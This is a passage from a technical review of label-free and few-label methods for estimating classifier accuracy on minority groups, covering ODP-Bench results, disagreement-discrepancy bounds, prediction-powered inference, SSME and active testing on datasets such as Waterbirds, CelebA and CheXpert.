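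The comparison shows that a one-class target is not enough to make these estimators fail, but PACS differs from the worst-group datasets in other ways too. Yu and colleagues explain that subpopulation datasets deliberately combine a dominant majority group with a spurious correlation, while datasets like PACS have fairly balanced data across domains, such as styles. Switching to PACS therefore removes the spurious correlation and much of the imbalance.

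PACS also has seven classes, while the three worst-group datasets have two. This difference may matter a lot. Five of the 29 targets in *ODP-Bench* have two classes: Waterbirds, CelebA, CheXpert, CivilComments and the tissue slides of Camelyon17. All five are among the six targets with the lowest average rank correlation, and they are the lowest five if the sign of meta-distribution energy is reversed. Camelyon17 is the most informative, because its target is a new hospital rather than a group chosen for a shortcut. Agreement had a rank correlation of −0.64 there.

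Class imbalance is another possible cause, and it doesn't require the network to rely on a shortcut. Waterbirds make up 23% of their training set and blond people 15% of theirs, so both target groups belong to the rarer class. Li and colleagues note that networks trained on unbalanced classes often mistake the rare class for the common one but seldom do the reverse. Adjusting confidence the same way for every class can then widen the gap between classes, even while it corrects the average.

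The estimators did worst on CheXpert, a result that is hard to explain by spurious correlation with the recorded attributes. *ODP-Bench* treats race and sex as the spurious attributes in CheXpert, but they are almost unrelated to the diagnosis. Yang and colleagues measured the association between attribute and label with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and found 0.87 for Waterbirds, 0.31 for CelebA and only 0.03 for CheXpert. A shortcut that nobody recorded, such as a medical device visible in the X-ray, could still explain the poor estimates.

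The spurious correlation probably contributes to the failures on Waterbirds and CelebA, since Liang and colleagues found that strengthening a shortcut made the relation between majority and minority accuracy less linear. The PACS results do not show how much it contributes. Waterbirds images are composites, so researchers could run a cleaner test by pasting the training birds onto random backgrounds, keeping the two classes and their proportions, and running the estimators on the same 642 test images.

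### Two classes with only one present

When a target contains only waterbirds, a model's accuracy is the share r of images that it classifies as waterbirds. Ranking models by r would give a perfect rank correlation with accuracy. But the estimators are not given the class, and some rely on assumptions that a one-class target violates.

Confidence optimal transport expects the class proportions of the source, which for Waterbirds means 23% waterbirds. If the model is fully confident in every prediction,

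estimated accuracy = 1 − |r − 0.23|

Once the true accuracy exceeds 23%, the estimate falls by one point for each point the accuracy rises, which would exactly reverse the ranking and give a rank correlation of −1. The measured correlation is −0.96. The same reasoning applies to CelebA, where the method assumes that 15% of the target is blond. *ODP-Bench* acknowledges that the method assumes little change in class proportions and that including it on these datasets might be unfair.

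The nuclear norm of fully confident predictions with two classes is proportional to √r + √(1 − r), where r is the fraction of images assigned to one class. It is highest when the model assigns half of the images to each class. If all the images belong to one class, the norm therefore rises with accuracy up to 50% and then falls, so it ranks models above 50% in reverse order. A perfect model scores lower than one with 50% accuracy and the same as one that is always wrong.

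Agreement depends on how accurate the other models are. Let m be their average accuracy, and suppose that errors are independent. Then

agreement with the others = r × m + (1 − r) × (1 − m)

A more accurate model agrees with the others more often when m is above 50%, but less often when m is below 50%, because most of the others are then wrong. The table shows what each formula gives.

| True accuracy | Estimate from confidence optimal transport | √r + √(1 − r) | Agreement, others 60% accurate | Agreement, others 40% accurate |
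|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 100% | 1.36 | 45% | 55% |
| 40% | 83% | 1.41 | 48% | 52% |
| 60% | 63% | 1.41 | 52% | 48% |
| 80% | 43% | 1.34 | 56% | 44% |
| 100% | 23% | 1.00 | 60% | 40% |

This reversal is less likely with more classes. With K classes and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, a more accurate model agrees more with the others as long as m is above 1/K. This threshold is 50% for two classes and 14% for the seven classes of PACS. Agreement could therefore rank models well on PACS and badly on CheXpert even if neither dataset had a spurious correlation.

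The measured correlations fit this pattern. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 69.1% on Waterbirds, 57.6% on CelebA and 41.7% on CheXpert. The rank correlations for agreement in *ODP-Bench* fall in the same order, from 0.47 to 0.16 to −0.53, and only CheXpert, where accuracy is below 50%, has a negative correlation. But the accuracies and correlations come from different networks, and three datasets are too few to confirm an explanation. The formula above also leaves out the correction that agreement-on-the-line makes using source data.

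### Six starting networks and 180 images

The 30 networks for each dataset come from only six pretrained networks, so they are not 30 independent tests of an estimator. The choice of pretrained network can have a large effect on worst-group accuracy. With ordinary training on Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues obtained 67.0% from a ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs, 49.4% from a ViT-B pretrained on the same data, and 26.5% from a ViT-B pretrained by CLIP.

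An estimator can therefore get a high rank correlation just by putting the six starting networks in the right order. If it did so but ranked the five seeds of each network exactly backwards, its rank correlation over all 30 models would still be 0.95. A developer who had already chosen a starting network and used the estimator to pick a seed would then get the worst one every time.

The small number of starting networks also makes chance results more likely. To be significant at the 5% level, a rank correlation has to be beyond about ±0.36 with 30 independent models and about ±0.89 with six. The effective number of independent models for these datasets is between six and 30. If it were six, an estimator that ranked models at random would exceed 0.7 about 7% of the time, and at least one of ten independent random estimators would do so about half the time. The 0.83 for difference of confidences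 on Waterbirds could therefore be due to chance. The correlations for confidence optimal transport on Waterbirds and CelebA are below about −0.89, and the calculation above predicts these reversals.

Having only 180 images of blond men adds more uncertainty. The standard error of almost four points for each accuracy is large compared with the differences between many of the models. If the true accuracies of the 30 networks on blond men had a standard deviation of 5 points and the sampling errors were independent, even an estimator that returned each true accuracy exactly would have a correlation of only about 0.80 with the measured values. Under the same assumptions, the limit for the 642 waterbirds would be about 0.93. The real limits are somewhat higher, because all the networks classify the same images and part of the sampling error affects them equally.

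Ranking different seeds of one network is even harder. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on CelebA had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across three seeds of ordinary training, which amounts to one or two faces out of 180. If the seeds in *ODP-Bench* varied as little, their true order would depend on which one or two faces the test set included.

### Choosing a model by its worst class

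A developer who only needs to choose a model can use accuracy on the worst class in held-out source data instead of these estimators. This requires class labels for the source data, as most of the estimators do, but no group labels or target data. Among the rules Yang and colleagues compared for choosing which version of a network to keep from a training run, this one did best on average, both on the six datasets mentioned earlier and on all 12. For several of the datasets, the table gives the average loss in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the best possible choice. CXRMultisite combines chest X-rays from two hospitals, with most pneumonia patients from one and most patients without pneumonia from the other.

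| Version kept | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | CXRMultisite | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 7.2 | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 8.2 | 10.2 |
| Lowest calibration error | 11.0 | 20.5 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 8.2 | 17.9 |

Worst-class accuracy works well on CelebA because a network that underpredicts "blond" misses blond women as well as blond men. A validation set with the training proportions contains few blond men, but it has nearly 3,000 blond people in total, enough to detect the problem. Taking the lower of the two class accuracies also guards against a network that errs the other way and labels everyone blond.

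The rule helps less when a shortcut barely lowers accuracy on either class as a whole. On CXRMultisite, its loss was only 1.3 points smaller than that of overall accuracy. Losses also varied considerably around their averages, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points on CelebA.

Choosing the version with the lowest calibration error performed worst of all the rules Yang and colleagues tried, which suggests that using confidence to choose a model is risky. Calibration on the source data mostly reflects the majority groups, so it can improve while the model gets worse on the minority groups.

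ALine-S applies the same line to every model's source accuracy. If the line slopes upwards, the method ranks the models by source accuracy, whatever their agreement on the target. Choosing a version with ALine-S would therefore mean choosing the one with the highest overall accuracy, which loses an average of 10.2 points of worst-group accuracy. ALine-D can rank the models differently because it also uses each model's agreement on the target.

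These results are not directly comparable with *ODP-Bench*'s. Yang and colleagues chose among versions of a model from one training run and measured how much accuracy that choice lost, while *ODP-Bench* ranked finished networks from different starting points. Neither tested the other's methods. Worst-class accuracy would be a useful baseline for *ODP-Bench*, since an estimator that ranks models less well than this baseline is of little use to a developer choosing between them.

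### Other recent tests

Two other recent evaluations went beyond ranking models but did not focus on worst groups. *Suitability Filter* (2025) describes a method for deciding whether a model is less accurate on a user's unlabelled data than on the developer's test data. A second model, trained on labelled source data, uses 12 signals, such as confidence and entropy, to estimate the probability that each prediction is right. A statistical test then compares the average estimates for the user's data and the test data. The filter approves the model only if the test rules out a drop larger than a chosen margin.

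On CivilComments, the filter made the right decision in 93.3% of cases, and approved the model in only 0.2% of the cases where its accuracy was lower. In about 8,400 trials on satellite images, it never approved a model whose accuracy had dropped by three points or more. However, the CivilComments tests used data from the same distribution as the source. The researchers say the method is for average performance and doesn't address changes in class proportions, so a target of blond men would be outside its scope for both reasons.

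Deciding whether accuracy has dropped is easier than estimating it. In the invented example, the model has 96.1% accuracy on the source and 60% on the minority group. If the filter's second model estimated 80% for the minority group, it would be 20 points too high, but a filter with a margin of zero would still correctly reject the model. If confident errors made the signals look the same on the minority group as on the source, the estimate would stay near 96%, and a filter with a margin of a few points could approve the model.

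The second evaluation, by Li and colleagues in October 2026, covers 6,572 test settings and six tasks, with an emphasis on changes in how images are acquired. Their tool estimates several measures besides accuracy, including recall for each class, which is closer to group accuracy than an overall average is. But recall for a class combines all the groups in that class, so even a perfect estimate of it might not reveal a failure on blond men.

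## Upper bounds and small labelled samples

None of the estimators described so far shows how much it might overestimate accuracy on a particular group. A developer deciding whether to deploy a model may prefer a cautious limit, such as an error rate of at most 50%, to a best guess that is sometimes far too optimistic. The developer can get such a limit from unlabelled data by making an assumption about the missing labels, or from a small labelled sample without that assumption.

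### The disagreement-discrepancy bound

A model's error rate is its rate of disagreement with the true labels. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, build on this by defining, for any two ways of labelling the inputs,

discrepancy = (disagreement on the target) − (disagreement on the source)

If one labelling is the model's and the other is the true one, then

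target error = source error + discrepancy between model and truth

The last term is unknown without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace the true labels with the predictions of a "critic", a second classifier trained to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The critic only measures how wrong the model could be, whereas other methods usually train models to disagree in order to make predictions more robust. The critic is a linear classifier on either the network's internal features or its raw class scores. They train it several times and keep the version with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.

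The bound needs one assumption, that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the truth's. The argument for it is that nobody chose the true labels to make this model look bad, whereas the critic's training does exactly that. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random samples,

target error ≤ source error + critic's discrepancy + sampling term

sampling term = square root of [ (n_S + 4 × n_T) × ln(1/δ) / (2 × n_S × n_T) ]

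where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target examples. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With 10,000 source examples, the sampling term is 5.4 points for the 642 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds test set, and 9.4 points for the 180 blond men in CelebA. These figures leave no target images for training the critic. If half of each group went to training, the terms would be 7.3 and 13.1 points.

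Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, so a developer cannot verify one without the other. They used target labels to check the assumption afterwards. Among shifts with at least 500 target examples, they could be practically certain that it held in 56% of cases for critics that used the features and in 26% for critics that used the raw scores. The remaining cases were inconclusive.

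### Validity and tightness

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound at 99% confidence on 11 image datasets. The table compares it with two estimators. "Valid" is the share of cases where the method did not overestimate accuracy, and errors are in percentage points. The last column is for networks trained by domain-adversarial methods, which make source and target features hard to tell apart.

| Method | Mean error | Valid | Mean overestimate when not valid | Valid, domain-adversarial training |
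|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.7 | 30.0% | 8.4 | 18.3% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 | 25.6% | 8.5 | 18.3% |
| Bound, critic on features | 28.1 | 100% | none | 100% |
| Bound, critic on raw scores | 15.0 | 98.9% | 0.1 | 75.0% |
| Bound on raw scores, no sampling term | 8.3 | 75.6% | 7.2 | 41.7% |

The bound was almost always valid for ordinary networks, but it was loose, partly because some BREEDS targets had as few as 68 images. At 99% confidence and with 10,000 source examples, the sampling term for 68 images is about 19 points.

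A developer could also make an ordinary estimator cautious by subtracting a fixed margin from its estimates. Rosenfeld and Garg fitted such a margin for ATC on all but one of the datasets and applied it to the remaining one, aiming for 95% validity. With the margin, ATC had the same mean error as the bound on raw scores, 15.0 points, and was valid in 94.4% of cases. In the other cases, it overestimated accuracy by almost nine points.

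The failures under domain-adversarial training were predictable. A critic with a large discrepancy can be used to separate source inputs from target inputs, because an input on which it disagrees with the model is probably a target input. With equal numbers of source and target inputs, the accuracy of this test is (1 + discrepancy) / 2. If training ensures that no classifier of this kind can separate source from target with more than 60% accuracy, the discrepancy cannot exceed 20 points, however inaccurate the model is on the target.

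### A minority group as the target

The 11 datasets include satellite images, tissue slides, corrupted photographs and unfamiliar subtypes, but no benchmark built around a known spurious correlation, such as Waterbirds or CelebA. The bound's performance on a minority group therefore has to be inferred from the theory.

In the earlier invented example, minority examples make up 5% of the source, accuracy on them is 60%, and the source error is 3.9%. Here the target consists of minority examples, such as waterbirds on land. The table shows the limit that each of three possible critics would give, excluding the sampling term.

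| Critic | Disagreement on target | Disagreement on source | Limit on target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels by the bird (the truth) | 40% | 3.9% | 40.0% |
| Labels by the background | 60% | 4.9% | 59.0% |
| Reverses the model's predictions on the minority only | 100% | 5.0% | 98.9% |

A linear critic can represent the true labelling if the network's features still describe the bird. Rosenfeld and Garg cite evidence that they often do, including work in which retraining only a network's last layer overcame a spurious correlation. When they do, the assumption holds and the bound is valid.

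The guarantee may still be of little use, because the background is also easy to read from the features. A critic that labels by background agrees with the model on 95.1% of the source but calls every waterbird on land a landbird, so it disagrees with the model on every one of these birds that the model gets right. With this critic, the guarantee gets worse as the model improves on the minority. The model's minority accuracy is 60%, and the guaranteed accuracy is 41%. If the model were right about 90% of the minority, the guarantee would fall to 14%.

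The third critic makes the bound useless, as a second model that always disagreed with the first did with D-BAT. Whether a linear critic can single out the minority group in this way depends on the features. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, enough for a linear classifier to fit almost any labelling of a few hundred training images. Measuring the discrepancy on held-out images removes the part due to memorisation, but not the part due to features that do identify the group.

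The opposite failure occurs if the network's features encode only the background. At the training proportions of Waterbirds, such a model has a source error of 5.0% and misclassifies every waterbird on land. A critic with the same features cannot separate those waterbirds from landbirds on land. If it disagrees with the model on the target, it must also disagree on the 74.1% of source images with a land background, so its discrepancy is at most 25.9 points. The bound would then guarantee about 69% accuracy on a group where the true accuracy is zero.

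This is more likely with a critic that uses raw scores, which Rosenfeld and Garg prefer because they give tighter bounds. With two classes there are only two raw scores, and they contain little information that the model does not use for its prediction.

### Where source and target overlap

The critic is trained to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs, so these objectives conflict on inputs that occur in both. Mishra and Liu (2025) argue in *ODD* that this conflict makes the bound more pessimistic than necessary. They train another classifier to distinguish source from target and give less weight to disagreement on target inputs that look like source inputs. They report tighter bounds that remain reliable.

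Their method also assumes that the model's errors in the overlapping region make up no larger a share of the whole target dataset than of the whole source dataset. This assumption can fail when the target is a minority group. In the invented example, errors on minority examples make up 2% of the source but 40% of a target that contains only the minority. If the method treated the whole group as overlap, nothing would push the critic to disagree there, and the upper bound on the error would be close to the source error of 3.9%. The correction is therefore unsafe for a group that is present but rare in the source.

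### The loss used to train the critic

Gradient-based training cannot maximise disagreement directly, because a small change in the critic usually leaves its predicted classes unchanged. It has to minimise a smooth loss instead. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proved that, with more than two classes, minimising the losses used in earlier work, including Rosenfeld and Garg's, is not guaranteed to maximise the discrepancy, even with unlimited data and no limit on the critic's complexity. The discrepancy the critic achieves may then be too small, and the bound too low.

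The problem affects inputs that are somewhat more common in the target than in the source. The best critic disagrees with the model on all of them. However, with K classes, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss is lower when the critic agrees with the model on any input whose source frequency is more than K / (2K − 2) of its target frequency. That threshold is 75% for three classes and 56% for ten. For two classes it is 100%, so the problem disappears.

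Marchant and colleagues propose a different loss for target inputs:

loss = −log(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the critic gives to the model's predicted class. On 130 combinations of shift and model, using the same 11 datasets, the new loss found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of cases. But the bounds still failed more often than they should have at high confidence levels, with either loss.

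Marchant and colleagues also state that minimizing their loss always leads to the largest discrepancy, given enough data and a flexible enough critic. This seems too strong for three or more classes. For an input that is 90% as common in the source as in the target, the combined loss is lowest when the critic gives the model's class a probability of 47%. The loss is the same whether the other 53% goes to one class or is split equally between two. In the first case the critic disagrees with the model, as it should, but in the second the model's class still has the largest probability, so the critic agrees. Minimizing the loss can therefore produce the right critic but isn't guaranteed to.

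None of this changes the results for Waterbirds or CelebA, because the old and new losses are equivalent with two classes. The difficulties with the background critic also remain.

### What an estimate is worth in labels

Labelling a few random members of the group gives an estimate that needs no assumption about the shift. In the invented example, the background critic and 642 unlabelled target images give a lower bound on accuracy of about 36% at 95% confidence, after accounting for the sampling term. A developer who labelled 15 random members of the group and found nine correct predictions would get the same bound at the same confidence.

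The same comparison works for estimators. If a model's accuracy on a group is p and the developer labels n random members, the measured accuracy has a mean absolute error of about

0.8 × square root of [ p × (1 − p) / n ]

Setting this equal to an estimator's mean error and solving for n gives the number of labels that would do equally well.

| Estimator's mean error | Equivalent labels at 50% accuracy | Equivalent labels at 90% accuracy |
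|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 4 | 1 |
| 10 points | 16 | 6 |
| 5 points | 64 | 23 |
| 2 points | 398 | 143 |

An estimator with a mean error of 10 points is about as accurate as an estimate from 16 randomly chosen labelled examples from the group. Even this comparison favours the estimator, because its mean error comes from other datasets and may be much larger on a group where a shortcut fails. The expected error from a random labelled sample depends only on the sample size and the group's true accuracy.

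Finding a group's members can take far more work than labelling them. If the group makes up 1% of the data and only a person can recognise its members, collecting 100 of them means screening about 10,000 examples, and collecting 16 means about 1,600. Knowing the attribute may not reduce this work much. Only 1.6% of the land photographs in the Waterbirds training set show waterbirds, so a developer who sorted by background would still have to look at about 1,000 photographs to find 16. Groups defined by a recorded attribute alone, such as the hospital that took an X-ray, need no screening.

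Searching only among the photographs that the model classifies as waterbirds would mean checking fewer photographs, but it has the same flaw as sorting by prediction, because the measured accuracy would always be 100%.

### Prediction-powered inference

A few labels can also correct a label-free estimate instead of replacing it. Let Z be 1 if the model is right about an example and 0 if it is wrong, and let g be any prediction of Z that needs no label, such as the model's confidence or ATC's verdict. With L labelled and U unlabelled examples, prediction-powered inference estimates the accuracy as

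λ × (mean of g over the U unlabelled examples) + (mean of Z − λ × g over the L labelled examples)

The first term uses the plentiful unlabelled data, and the second uses the labelled examples to correct the first term's bias. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however poor g is, and that with a suitable λ its variance is no higher than that of an estimate from the labels alone.

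ATC estimated 80% accuracy for the invented minority group, but the true accuracy was 60%. Suppose the developer labels 50 members and finds that 40 are above ATC's threshold but the model is right about only 30 of the 50. With λ = 1, the correction is −20 points and the estimate becomes 60%.

The correction is essential. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) also computed confidence intervals from predictions without correcting for their errors, and these intervals missed the true value in every application.

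How many labels the method saves depends on the correlation ρ between g and Z within the group. If unlabelled examples are plentiful and λ has its best value,

equivalent number of labels = L / (1 − ρ²)

ATC placed 100 of the 500 minority examples below its threshold. If the model was wrong about all 100, ρ is 0.61, and 50 labels are worth 80. If it was wrong about only half of them, ρ is 0.10, and 50 labels are worth about 50. In the second case, keeping λ at 1 would make the 50 labels worth only 33. Because the formula uses the square of ρ, confidence can help even when it is negatively correlated with correctness, as it was on CelebA's worst group, provided that λ can be negative.

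*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many labels a study needs to detect an effect. They reduce to the classical formulas when the predictions carry no information. Treating predictions as true labels makes the required sample look smaller than it is.

The labelled examples must come from the group itself. ATC's threshold makes its two kinds of mistake cancel across the whole source, so a correction measured there would be close to zero and would leave the minority estimate at 80%. The method therefore reduces the number of group members that need labels, but someone still has to find them.

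### Several models and twenty labels

Developers often have several models for the same task. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, use all of their scores together in a method called SSME, for semi-supervised model evaluation. It assumes that the examples of each class form their own cloud of scores, with one dimension per model when there are two classes. The method works as follows:

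1. Give every unlabelled example a provisional probability of belonging to each class, based on the models' average score.
2. Estimate the shape of each class's cloud, counting each example in proportion to its probability. Labelled examples count fully towards their true class.
3. Use the clouds to update the probabilities, and repeat steps 2 and 3.
4. Draw labels for the unlabelled examples from the final probabilities, compute each model's accuracy, and average over many draws.

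With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, SSME estimated accuracy to within 1.5 points on average over five two-class tasks, including predicting hospital outcomes and detecting toxic comments. The closest competing method was off by 3.4 points. Using the labels alone gave 5.6 times SSME's error with 20 labels, 3.0 times with 50 and 1.6 times with 100.

Shanmugam and colleagues also estimated how well models that predict critical outcomes perform within demographic groups of emergency patients. Averaged over four measures, including accuracy and calibration, SSME's error was 5.3 times lower than that of the labels alone for groups defined by sex, 2.6 times lower for race and 2.4 times lower for age. Labels alone are a weak baseline because 20 labels include few members of any one group.

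These groups contain patients with and without the outcome, so they are broader than the groups that determine worst-group accuracy. SSME also fits its clouds to all patients together and then applies them to each group, which works if patients with the same scores have the same chance of a critical outcome in every group. A shortcut breaks that condition. If every model confidently classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird, the bird's scores lie in the middle of the landbird cloud, so SSME will probably label it a landbird and count all the models as correct.

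Labelled examples could reveal the mistake, but a random sample of 20 from data with the Waterbirds training proportions has only a 21% chance of including any waterbirds on land. Shanmugam and colleagues assume that the labelled and unlabelled data come from the same distribution, and leave shifts between the two to future work.

### Choosing which examples to label

Active testing tries to label the most informative examples. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) describes the usual setting, in which the model is fixed, the developer has a large pool of unlabelled examples, and labelling is so expensive that other costs hardly matter. The developer picks examples one at a time, using the labels obtained so far to choose the next.

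Picking examples on which the model is likely to fail would make it look worse than it is. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, show how to remove this bias by weighting. In the simplest version, each of M draws picks example i from a pool of N with probability q_i, and

estimated error = (1/M) × sum over the labelled examples of error_i / (N × q_i)

An example twice as likely to be picked counts half as much. Kossen and colleagues found that well-chosen examples also reduce the variance of the estimate. They tested the method on datasets including Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100, neither of which was built around a shortcut. Shanmugam and colleagues found SSME more accurate than active testing overall, but they did not include active testing in their comparison by demographic group.

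For a rare group, the main benefit is that the developer needs fewer labels to find its members. Suppose 10,000 land photographs include 100 waterbirds, and a second model flags 500 photographs that include 80 of them. The developer labels 250 of the flagged photographs and 250 of the other 9,500. This should find about 40 waterbirds, whereas labelling 500 random photographs would find about five.

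The search can miss errors, however, if the two models share a shortcut. Suppose the model under test is right about 60 of the 80 flagged waterbirds and wrong about all 20 that the second model missed, so its true accuracy on the group is 60%. In the estimate, each waterbird found among the unflagged photographs has to count for 38, and each flagged one for two. In 59% of such samples, the developer would find no unflagged waterbirds and would estimate an accuracy of about 75%. The weighting is correct on average over many samples, but a developer has only one sample. Labelling more of the unflagged photographs reduces the risk, but brings the labelling effort closer to that of a random search.

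### Two validation images per group

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) shows what can happen when researchers rely on the few labelled minority examples in a validation set. The study compared ways to correct networks that rely on a shortcut, using deliberately small datasets. Four of the five tasks used 800 training and 200 validation images, with eight training and two validation images in each minority group. The "symmetric" versions of these tasks have two minority groups and the "asymmetric" versions have one. The fifth task, which uses microscope images of ovarian follicles, had larger minority groups.

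The table gives accuracies before any correction. "Average" is the mean of the four group accuracies, with each group counting equally.

| Task | Worst group, validation | Worst group, test | Average, validation | Average, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square, symmetric | 0% | 1.8% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Bright or dark square, asymmetric | 0% | 12.0% | 68.7% | 68.1% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 0% | 7.3% | 48.0% | 51.3% |
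| Smiling, asymmetric | 0% | 1.0% | 56.7% | 59.4% |
| Blond, symmetric | 50% | 38.2% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 50% | 40.6% | 79.2% | 76.2% |
| Tumour tissue, symmetric | 0% | 9.2% | 75.0% | 55.3% |
| Follicles | 54.2% | 48.1% | 79.2% | 72.5% |

Most of the validation figures look reasonable, partly because these networks failed so badly on the minority groups that two images were enough to show it. But accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and even two correct predictions rule out only accuracies below 22% at 95% confidence.

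The tumour task shows how misleading such a result can be. The network classified 198 of the 200 validation images correctly. Its two errors were on the only two images from one minority group, so it scored 100% on the other minority group. If the network was also right about every majority image in the test set, its test accuracy on that other group was only about 12%.

The errors get worse when developers use the same images to choose between models. If 20 models each had 40% accuracy on a group and made independent predictions, there would be a 97% chance that at least one was right about both images. Real models make correlated predictions, which lowers this figure, but any model that passes by luck will look like the best choice.

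Delzer and Bender used P-ClArC, a correction that removes the direction representing the shortcut from one layer of the network. They chose the layer by average group accuracy on the validation set. For the asymmetric version of the hair-colour task, validation accuracy was highest when they corrected layer 1, while test accuracy was highest for layer 6. The model they selected had an average group accuracy of 77.1% on the test set, hardly better than the 76.2% before correction. Validation accuracy generally overestimated test accuracy for the corrected models.

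Inferred groups made the choice of model even less reliable. For the symmetric smiling task, Delzer and Bender also assigned images to groups with SpRAy, a tool that clusters images by which parts of them influenced the network's prediction. Only six of the 30 images in one inferred minority group belonged there. With RR-ClArC, another correction method, the model chosen using the true groups reached an average group accuracy of 68.7%, but the one chosen using the inferred groups reached only 57.0%. Another candidate was about as accurate as the model chosen using the true groups, but it was not selected because of the mislabelled validation images.

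As with slices, choosing on one half of the labelled examples and measuring on the other half would remove the selection bias. But with two validation images per minority group, each step would have only one image from each of those groups.
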